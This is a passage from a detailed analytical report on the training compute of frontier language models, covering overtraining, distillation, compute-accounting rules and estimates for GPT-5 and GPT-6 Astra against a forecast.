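| Full size | 100 trillion | $1.0 billion | $6.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| A half | 240 trillion | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
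| A third | 520 trillion | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| A quarter | 1,120 trillion | $2.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| A fifth | 2,530 trillion | $5.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.3 billion |

Halving the model's size adds $0.2 billion to the cost of training and saves $3 billion on serving. A model a third of the original size is the cheapest overall. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of data can make up for having so few parameters.

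The bottom rows are probably too optimistic. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens at very high ratios.

Reasoning models use more tokens per request, which strengthens the case for overtraining. A small model can also make several attempts with the compute a large model uses for one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes this repeated sampling in the calculation and again finds that overtrained models are the better choice.

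Data is the main obstacle. Even the half-size model needs 240 trillion tokens, more than the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes a leading company might have. Distillation is attractive because it lets a small model learn more from each token.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

The simpler kind of distillation fine-tunes the smaller model on text generated by the teacher. For a reasoning model, the text includes the full chain of reasoning as well as the answer. The developer doesn't need the teacher's parameters, so this also works with a rival's model accessed over the internet.

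The other kind trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For each position in the text, the loss is:

loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of". For simplicity, only three continuations are possible:

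| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 40% |
| coffee | 30% | 20% |
| water | 10% | 40% |

The loss is −(0.6 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.4), or 1.12. It would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training on this loss raises the student's probabilities for tea and coffee and lowers the one for water. In ordinary pre-training, the student would see only the word that came next in the document. If that was "tea", training would lower the probability of coffee as well, although it was already too low. The student would need many similar sentences to learn the probabilities that the teacher supplies with a single sentence.

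Either kind can use text written by a person or the teacher, which is called off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher provides probabilities for each token, so the student gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. The teacher's feedback covers every token, whereas RL grades only the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives this difference as the reason distillation usually learns faster.

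In an experiment in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), distillation improved a small model much faster than RL alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 10% on the AIME mathematics competition. With a variant of on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it passed 41% within 150 updates. With RL alone, it reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. However, the teacher had already been through RL on the same kind of task, and the comparison doesn't count that training.

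On-policy distillation also has the same bottleneck as RL, because the student has to generate the attempts. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), guiding the student with three models instead of one lengthened each training step by only 20%, since generation took most of the time. But the teacher must stay loaded throughout. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a small mathematics model, notes that using DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher takes at least one extra eight-chip server. The model was instead trained with RL alone, for $26,000. Off-policy distillation is cheaper and may often be enough. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation is not always better, and that earlier comparisons often also changed other settings, such as the learning rate.

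### When distillation beats ordinary pre-training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the largest controlled study of distillation in pre-training. The researchers trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. One set of experiments used six compute-optimal teachers and varied the size and data of the students at fixed compute. Another kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. From these runs, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

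The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A teacher with lower loss usually produced a better student, but past a certain point the student could no longer follow the teacher's predictions and ended up worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar result from longer runs of 300 billion tokens, in which a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion.

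Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on what the developer has to pay for. For large models, the total compute is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute for the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

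If the teacher already exists, the third term drops out. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation then beats ordinary pre-training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary pre-training does at least as well, because the student can learn from the data without the teacher's help.

If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pre-training always gives a better student, because the teacher's compute can be used on the student instead. A new teacher can be worth training only if it will have several students or the developer also wants to sell it.

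OpenAI already had GPT-4.5 and had sold it as a product, so the third option meets the condition about the teacher. Generating the teacher's predictions would still use a good part of the $200 million. If the student is half as large as GPT-4.5, the predictions add two thirds to the compute needed to train it. A total of 1e26 FLOP would then split into 6e25 for training the student and 4e25 for running the teacher. OpenAI could store the predictions and reuse them for other students.

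It is less clear whether 1e26 FLOP is below the point where ordinary pre-training catches up with distillation. Even a run combining the study's largest model with its largest dataset would take only 4e22 FLOP, so the formula would have to hold at 2,500 times that scale. The evidence therefore supports distilling GPT-4.5 if text was scarce, but it doesn't show that distillation would have given OpenAI a better base model than spending the full 1e26 FLOP on ordinary pre-training with newer data.

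### What developers have done

DeepSeek used the simplest method for its R1-Distill models, fine-tuning small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning that R1 had generated. Alibaba combined both kinds of distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first trained five dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 30 billion on answers from larger models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Hugging Face cites Alibaba's claim that this took about a tenth of the chip-hours of RL and gave better results. The saving depends on having a teacher that can already reason.

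Meta's Llama 4 is the closest public parallel to the forecast's third option, since Meta used a very large model to teach much smaller ones during pre-training. *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) gives the teacher, Behemoth, 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Its student Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and 400 billion in total. Meta trained Maverick on both the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and changed the balance between them during training. Meta computed most of the teacher's predictions during Behemoth's own training, so it didn't have to run the large model over the same text again. Maverick was also heavily overtrained, with about 22 trillion tokens of training data according to the newsletter Interconnects, or 1,300 per active parameter.

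Meta also applied RL to Behemoth itself, but had to rebuild its RL software to handle the model's 2 trillion parameters. It discarded 95% of Behemoth's fine-tuning examples, compared with about half for smaller models. OpenAI could have avoided some of this work by doing RL on a smaller student.

In 2026, developers mostly used distillation to merge specialist models into one, because RL in one field tends to erode skills from an earlier stage. Microsoft did this for MAI-Thinking-1, DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi for MiMo-V2-Flash, and Nvidia used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and started from the same base model. For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier version of the model, which helped restore skills that later training had weakened. Cursor's Composer 2.5 had no separate teacher. The model made predictions with a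 hint about the desired behaviour, and learned to match them without the hint.

This method would have made the third option more practical. If OpenAI had divided the 17,600 RL steps among ten specialists training in parallel, each would have taken about 41 days instead of more than 400. OpenAI would still have had to distil the specialists into one model and find enough tasks in each field. It could also have applied RL to GPT-4.5 and then distilled it into a smaller model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3. In that case, most of the RL budget would have gone to training the teacher.

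### Did frontier models keep shrinking?

The third option would have continued a trend toward smaller models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the best models had shrunk by about a factor of ten since GPT-4. He put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion total parameters, GPT-4o at around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. He inferred the sizes by comparing prices and speeds with a model of serving costs. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55 tokens a second for $30 per million. Erdil warned that his estimate for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two.

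Companies moved to smaller models partly because ChatGPT's success increased demand. Serving became a much larger part of the cost, so companies overtrained their models. They had also adopted the compute-optimal rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, which favours smaller models. Reasoning models made fast, cheap tokens more valuable, and model-written text let companies use more compute without making the student larger. Erdil also thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. He seems to have been wrong about Sonnet, since Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

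Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the change in scaling rule could happen only once and better chips make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

By 2026, the largest models had grown again, at least in total parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The sizes of closed models are much less certain. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates them by testing models on obscure facts, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store each fact. It fits the relationship between score and size on 89 open models, then extrapolates to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

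Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers who reran Li's code, got only about 1.5 trillion for the same model and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Li's code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated small models' scores and distorted the extrapolation. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Benjamin and Lawrence don't consider their own numbers reliable either, because the result changes so much with the method, but they think the basic idea is sound.

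All these estimates for GPT-5.5 are well above Erdil's 200 billion for GPT-4o, so the sharp fall in model size during 2023 and 2024 had probably ended. The consultancy Omdia found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). The number of active parameters may not have recovered. V4 Pro uses 49 billion per token, about a sixth of the 280 billion that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. Companies can now store a very large model while keeping the cost of each token low, which reduces the need to distil it into a smaller one.

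### Does the teacher's compute count?

A student's training run can look small because much of the compute went into its teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that rules based on training compute usually miss this. Epoch AI's estimates also leave out the teacher's compute, because they add up only a model's pre-training and post-training.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. The compute for Maverick's student run is calculated from its active parameters and training tokens, and the forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* puts Behemoth's training at 5e25 FLOP. The other model is a hypothetical one a fifth the size of GPT-4.5, with 4e25 FLOP of pre-training and 2e25 of RL. GPT-4.5 is assumed to have taken 3e26 FLOP.

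| Compute included | Llama 4 Maverick | Hypothetical student of GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 2.2e24 FLOP | 6e25 FLOP |
| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 1.5e25 FLOP | 1.3e26 FLOP |
| Student's training, teacher's predictions and teacher's training | 6.5e25 FLOP | 4.3e26 FLOP |

The hypothetical student's total rises from well below 1e26 FLOP to more than four times that, and Maverick's grows almost thirtyfold. Maverick's middle figure somewhat overstates the extra compute, because Meta obtained most of the predictions while training Behemoth.

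These differences can decide whether a model faces the additional safety duties that the European Union imposes above 1e25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer leave out the compute that trained the teacher. But the developer must count the compute used to generate private training text, including text it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. This can add a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pre-training budget.

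California and New York set the threshold at 1e26 operations. Both states count the original training run and any later training or fine-tuning of the model, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's law at first also had a provision for models distilled from a frontier model, but the state removed it in 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

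Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for including the teacher's compute in the student's total, because developers could otherwise move compute into the teacher to stay below a threshold. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, which excluded the cost of developing R1. They would exempt models that other developers have released openly, since anyone can use those and their training compute is often unknown. A developer's own open releases might still count for about six months, so that it couldn't avoid counting a teacher by publishing it.

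If Behemoth had ten students, counting the teacher in full for each one would include its 5e25 FLOP ten times in a sum of training compute, although Meta paid for it once. Estimates of a company's spending should therefore count the teacher only once. Including the teacher's full compute is more informative when judging what a single student might be able to do, because the student benefits from the teacher's training no matter how many other students there are.

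Under the third option, the forecast total is 1e27 FLOP without GPT-4.5's training and 1.3e27 with it. GPT-4.5's training makes a larger difference if each RL operation costs four times as much as a pre-training operation. $2 billion then buys only 3.3e26 FLOP, and including GPT-4.5's training nearly doubles the total to 6.3e26.

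## How much compute did GPT-5 use, and why?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and did not disclose its training compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5e25 FLOP, a twentieth of what AI Futures Project had forecast. Epoch AI thinks the figure is probably below 1e26. By the median estimate, GPT-5 used a little over twice as much compute as GPT-4 and between a twelfth and a half as much as GPT-4.5. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about two weeks.

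OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but it has not published the number of chips or the length of the run. Outsiders can't estimate its compute by multiplying chips by time, as they did for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI had to guess the size of each training stage.

### Rebuilding the estimate

Epoch AI assumed an amount of pre-training compute and added 10% to 200% of it for RL. GPT-4o is a natural reference point for pre-training, since many outsiders think GPT-5 shares its base. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, but allowed for 1e25 to 5e25 in its study of OpenAI's 2024 spending. The table combines these figures with three levels of RL compute. The middle level, 45%, is halfway between 10% and 200% on a logarithmic scale.

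| Pre-training | Total with RL at 10% | Total with RL at 45% | Total with RL at 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e25 FLOP | 1.1e25 FLOP | 1.4e25 FLOP | 3e25 FLOP |
| 3.8e25 FLOP | 4.2e25 FLOP | 5.5e25 FLOP | 1.1e26 FLOP |
| 5e25 FLOP | 5.5e25 FLOP | 7.2e25 FLOP | 1.5e26 FLOP |

The central cell is close to Epoch AI's median. Within these ranges, the total exceeds 1e26 FLOP only if OpenAI used more compute for RL than for pre-training.

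None of the inputs comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI inferred the figure of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o from the model's test scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to models with known training compute, read off the compute that matched GPT-4o's score, and took the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. The same method gave 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, well below the 1e26 to 6e26 implied by that model's cluster and training time. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because longer reasoning raises their scores, so GPT-5's own results can't be used as a check.

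The RL range may also be too narrow at the top. Epoch AI estimated that o1's RL used 1% to 30% of its base model's compute, and OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Ord found that token use by o3 and GPT-5 was consistent with another tenfold increase between those models. Two tenfold increases would bring GPT-5's RL to 100% of its base model's compute if o1's share was 1%, or to 500%, for a training total of 2.3e26 FLOP, if o1's share was 5%. The second increase is only Ord's inference, but if it is right, any error in o1's share is multiplied by about 100 in the estimate for GPT-5.

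### What is known about the base model

The forecasters now think that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model, though they note in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that this is outsiders' general guess and nobody has confirmed it. Their evidence is a sentence in *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article about Google's AI chips. It says that OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The article gives no source for this claim, and it contrasts OpenAI's difficulties with Google's success to praise Google's hardware. The claim also holds only if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as successful or widely deployed.

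GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is about October 2024, a year later than GPT-4o's or GPT-4.5's. If post-training can't extend a cutoff, as the forecasters assumed, OpenAI must have either continued pre-training an older base model on newer text or trained a new one. Continuing pre-training would add some compute to GPT-4o's 3.8e25 FLOP, but we can't infer how much from the cutoff.

GPT-5 also answered much faster than GPT-4.5, which many people took as a sign of a smaller model. Nesov disagrees, because GPT-4.5 would have become faster just by moving from H100 servers to Blackwell racks.

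Price is slightly better evidence. OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a sixtieth and a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's prices, and gave a 50% discount on jobs that could wait. Nesov calculated whether OpenAI could sell a model with 1 trillion active parameters that cheaply. Such a model needs 2e18 operations to read a million tokens. A GB200 chip running at 60% utilisation in 8-bit does that in 11 minutes, which comes to $0.59 if the chip costs its owner $3.20 an hour. The discounted price was about $0.62, so OpenAI could have barely covered its costs. But Google's cloud was charging $11 an hour for a Blackwell chip at the time, and at that rate the same tokens would cost about $2. A very large GPT-5 was therefore possible only if OpenAI had plenty of cheap Blackwell chips and accepted almost no margin on discounted jobs.

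Timing is the strongest argument against a large base model. The evaluation group METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so OpenAI had nearly finished the model by early July. Nesov thinks Blackwell racks may have become available in large numbers only in late April. That would leave about ten weeks for RL on hardware suited to a model with trillions of parameters. At 50 tokens a second, ten weeks allows about 3,000 sequential steps of 100,000 tokens each. OpenAI could have started RL earlier on H100 servers, but it would have been slow and inefficient for such a large model.

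### Nesov's case for an expensive small model

Nesov accepts that GPT-5 was probably small, but argues that it could still have cost about $1 billion to train. He imagines a mixture of experts with 250 billion active parameters and 1 to 2 trillion in total. At his ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, the compute-optimal training set for it is about 31 trillion tokens, which takes 5e25 FLOP. Now suppose that OpenAI overtrained it tenfold, on 310 trillion tokens:

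- Pre-training takes 5e26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit, that is 175 million H100-hours, or 72 days on 100,000 chips.
- RL gets the same amount of chip time, for another 175 million hours, but performs fewer operations.
- The total is 350 million H100-hours, which cost $700 million to $1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour.

If RL ran at a quarter of pre-training's efficiency, this model would have taken about 6.3e26 FLOP, roughly twelve times Epoch AI's median estimate and probably more than GPT-4.5. Users couldn't distinguish it by speed or price from a model trained with much less compute, because those depend on the model's size and the hardware it runs on.

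The scenario makes commercial sense. Under the standard loss formula, with both exponents at 0.3, training a model on ten times the compute-optimal amount of data lowers the loss as much as training a compute-optimal model 2.6 times as large. The larger model would take 3.4e26 FLOP to train, about the scale of GPT-4.5. By choosing the smaller model, OpenAI would have spent about 50% more on pre-training but saved about 60% on every token it served.

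But it requires 310 trillion tokens of text, which Nesov himself calls unlikely. Five passes over 62 trillion would be enough, though, and repeating text that often should do little harm to a model this size. He points to gpt-oss-120b, a small open model that OpenAI released in the same week as GPT-5, which apparently trained on 100 to 200 trillion tokens. He also assumes an optimistic chip speed. At the speed Nvidia measured for H100s in 8-bit, pre-training would take 156 days. Even at that speed, a cluster that finished training GPT-4.5 in September 2024 had time for both stages before July.

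Nesov also asks where OpenAI's money went if GPT-5 was cheap, since the company spent something like $8 billion on training compute while developing it. Experiments could account for the spending even if GPT-5 was small, because only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final runs.

A pre-training run of 5e26 FLOP would count as full-scale, so the scenario can't be true if Patel and colleagues are right about OpenAI's record since GPT-4o. Their claim is unsourced, but it fits the weak reception of GPT-4.5 and the forecasters' current view of the base model. Epoch AI's estimate is the more likely of the two, but Nesov's calculation is a good reason to leave perhaps a one-in-five chance that GPT-5 used several times 1e26 FLOP.

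### Why OpenAI stopped at a small run

Epoch AI's first reason is that post-training for reasoning let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search with far less pre-training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, took a similar view in a post quoted by Transformer. He thought there was still easy progress to make in reasoning, and that pre-training was on hold until those gains slowed.

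A comparison with Grok 4 shows that OpenAI didn't need a record training run to compete. xAI used about 5e26 FLOP on Grok 4, ten times Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5 still beat Grok 4 on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4 stayed ahead on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, scoring 66.7% to GPT-5's 65.7% on the first set and 16% to 9.9% on the harder second set. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different data and methods.

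High returns from post-training explain why a small run could be enough, but not why OpenAI stopped there. A company that gets so much from post-training would normally do more of it, and Epoch AI considers two ways OpenAI could have done so.

One option was to post-train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too much compute for experiments. Repeating Khatri and colleagues' trials on a model with 500 billion active parameters would take the equivalent of about 60 million H100-hours. GPT-5's entire final run would have taken about as many if it used 5e25 FLOP, with RL using 45% as much compute as pre-training and running at a quarter of its efficiency. OpenAI could have afforded the trials, but it would have been harder to run them, learn from them and complete the final run in the few months when suitable hardware was available.

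OpenAI could instead have kept post-training a small model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the training data for this, which is plausible given how much it would need. To get from 3.8e25 to 3e26 FLOP, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need RL on about 50 million tasks, counting repeats, with 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens at each. If the model could see each task 25 times, OpenAI would need 2 million different long tasks with reliable grading, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it had.

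OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release GPT-5 soon. Anthropic's models had consistently beaten OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, who works for Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and that this was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective. OpenAI could wait another year for a much larger model or release a better reasoning model by the summer. This account is persuasive, but the Epoch AI and Transformer articles behind it are not independent. Transformer relied on You for its account, and the person who wrote its article also copy-edited Epoch AI's. Neither article quotes anyone who took part in the decision.

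OpenAI may have used a small base model for GPT-5 because it had no good large one, but more likely it did so because large runs were slow, produced expensive models and left less compute for everything else. Semafor cited a report in *The Information* that technical hurdles and staff departures had limited OpenAI's progress before GPT-5, and in 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had "overcome their pre-training issues". However, GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were about what you would expect from its compute, so OpenAI could evidently train a large model that worked.

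### The distillation objection

Serving costs are another reason to keep GPT-5 small, but Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have done a large training run and still kept these costs low by distilling the resulting model into a smaller, faster one.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't help explain a low compute figure, because Epoch AI's estimates leave out the teacher's compute. Counting GPT-4.5 as the teacher, at 3e26 FLOP, would raise the figure for GPT-5 sevenfold. OpenAI did use a teacher of some kind, since its researchers said at the launch that they had trained GPT-5 on synthetic data generated by o3, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand*. The forecasters had traced both versions of o3 to base models much smaller than GPT-4.5, so counting o3 would probably add far less compute. The amount of data o3 generated is unknown.

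Serving capacity probably mattered more than Epoch AI allows. Less than two weeks after the release, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them "because we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). Altman was arguing for huge investments in data centres at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. If the remark is true, OpenAI would have had difficulty selling a larger GPT-5 even if it had finished one in time.

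### What OpenAI could have used

GPT-5 used about 5% of the 1e27 FLOP upper limit that Dean derived from a chip count for mid-2025. A shortage of chips can explain why OpenAI didn't reach that limit, but not why it used so much less. A run of 3e26 FLOP, GPT-4.5's probable size, takes 87 days on 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI had already done a run of that size in 2024.

So OpenAI could have put several times more compute into GPT-5 but chose not to. It probably could not have turned 1e27 FLOP into a good reasoning model by August, because it did not have enough Blackwell racks, the tested methods or perhaps the training tasks. Nesov thinks OpenAI had too few working racks for RL on a model of GPT-4.5's size until late 2025. The chips the forecasters had counted on were in service, but apparently there were too few of them.

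### Scoring the forecast

The next table compares the forecast with both views of GPT-5. The costs in the middle column are based on $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The lower cost applies if RL is as efficient as pre-training, and the higher cost applies if it is a quarter as efficient.

| | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate | Nesov's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1e27 FLOP | 5e25 FLOP | about 6e26 FLOP |
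| Cost of computing | $2 billion | $70 million to $130 million | $700 million to $1 billion |
| Post-training share of cost | 20% to 90%, with about 50% slightly favoured | 29% to 89% | 50% |
| Base model | GPT-4.5 or a new one of similar size | smaller, probably continued from GPT-4o's | small and heavily overtrained |

The forecast overestimated total compute by a factor of 20 and cost by a factor of 15 to 30, according to Epoch AI's estimate. It overestimated both by less than a factor of three according to Nesov's figures.

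The forecast's range for post-training's share of the cost nearly matches the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates, but both are so wide that the match is only weak evidence that the forecast was right. Epoch AI's range for RL corresponds to 9% to 67% of all operations, or 29% to 89% of the cost if each RL operation costs four times as much as a pre-training operation. The ranges are wide because nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual share.

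The forecasters were probably wrong about GPT-5's base model. GPT-5 looks more like their third option, a smaller base with heavy post-training, but that option included $1.8 billion of post-training, many times what Epoch AI's estimate implies. Nesov suspects that with GPT-5.5, in 2026, OpenAI eventually did what the forecasters expected. He thinks GPT-5.5 is about the size of GPT-4.5 and may share its pre-training.

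In February 2026, the forecasters published their own review of the *AI 2027* scenario, which contained the same number. In the scenario, as quoted in *Checking in on AI-2027*, the fictional leading company's latest public model "was trained with 10^27 FLOP". AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Compute had grown mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a run larger than GPT-4.5's, though it called its uncertainty "extremely wide". If GPT-4.5 took between 1e26 and 6e26 FLOP, the scenario overestimated the industry's largest run by a factor of about two to ten. The error for GPT-5 is bigger because OpenAI didn't use its largest run for its main product.

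Bettors on Manifold did somewhat better, with a median of around 6.5e26 FLOP, thirteen times Epoch AI's median of 5e25. Epoch AI's figure lies on the boundary between the question's two lowest ranges. Under the rules, a figure on a boundary counts toward the higher range, in this case 5e25 to 1.5e26, which bettors had given a 10% chance.

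## Has any model reached 1e27 FLOP, and how was it trained?

No developer has announced a training run that passed 1e27 FLOP. According to a December 2026 post by Our World in Data, the highest estimate for any model in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. That is 6% below 1e27, but the estimate is too rough to show whether Astra passed it. In September 2025, Epoch AI had predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-5, which turned out to be Astra, would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

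### Why Epoch AI expected a larger run

Companies had been able to scale up post-training cheaply because it was a small part of the training budget. Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training would soon cost about as much as tripling the entire budget, so this growth could not last much more than another year. After that, OpenAI would have to increase total compute to keep improving its models. It would have enough chips to do so, because its stock of them had kept growing while its training runs had not.

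Epoch AI thought the prediction could fail if good text and RL tasks ran short. It also thought the answer might depend on whether the compute total includes training a larger model that generates data for the flagship.

The prediction was almost certainly right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra came from its largest-ever training run. "Largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than total compute, but at the 8-bit speed Nvidia measured, 100,000 Blackwell chips would pass GPT-4.5's probable total of 3e26 FLOP in about a month.

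### Estimating GPT-6 Astra's compute

OpenAI has given a chip count for Astra but no figure in FLOP. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called the model "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Axios reports that those GPUs are at Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar number in a post on X, writing "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline, but its text describes them as server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs and, at roughly 140 kilowatts per rack, need 14 gigawatts. That is more than the roughly 11 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres had in 2024, by a SemiAnalysis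 estimate cited in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Astra's GPUs would fit in about 1,400 racks, so an estimate based on 100,000 racks would be 72 times too high.

With 100,000 GB200 chips, 40% utilisation and 90 days of training, the hardware formula gives:

100,000 × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.8e26 FLOP

This result assumes 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, which doubles the result to 1.6e27 FLOP. The next table shows results for different run lengths and for the speeds Nvidia measured when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on these chips.

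| Length of run | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 16-bit, measured speed | 8-bit, measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2e26 | 1.0e27 | 4.5e26 | 5.4e26 |
| 90 days | 7.8e26 | 1.6e27 | 6.7e26 | 8.2e26 |
| 120 days | 1.0e27 | 2.1e27 | 8.9e26 | 1.1e27 |
| 180 days | 1.6e27 | 3.1e27 | 1.3e27 | 1.6e27 |

The length of the run is the main unknown, because at the measured speeds 8-bit training adds only 22% to the compute. The number format seems to matter as much as the length only if utilisation is held fixed. Epoch AI's figure of 9.4e26 FLOP corresponds to 104 days of 8-bit training at the measured speed.

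*GPT 6*, a web page that collects information about the model, estimates that training started around January 2026 and pre-training ended around July. If all 100,000 chips ran for those six months, Astra's training would have used well over 1e27 FLOP in either format. But the dates are approximate, and OpenAI may have started on fewer chips and added more as Stargate's buildings opened.

Artificial Analysis gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. Assuming that post-training can't extend a cutoff, OpenAI must still have been pre-training after April. It may have started in January and added newer text along the way. If it instead fixed its training data in April and only then began pre-training, it had two to three months before July, enough for 5e26 to 8e26 FLOP at the measured 8-bit speed.

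Several other things could move the total:

- Breakdowns would lower it. With Meta's improved restart method, a cluster of 100,000 chips does productive work 80% of the time, so 120 days in 8-bit would yield about 9e26 FLOP.
- RL would lower it too, if the same chips did both stages. Suppose that 30 of the 120 days went to RL at a quarter of pre-training's efficiency. The total would fall from 1.1e27 to 8.8e26.
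- "More than 100,000" is a minimum. With 130,000 chips, every figure in the table would be 30% higher.

Counting operations from the model's size would be harder still. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped", which means it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. This repetition affects an estimate based on the model's size but not one based on the chip count. If Astra ran half of its layers twice, each token would take 1.5 times as many operations as the 6 × N × D formula gives.

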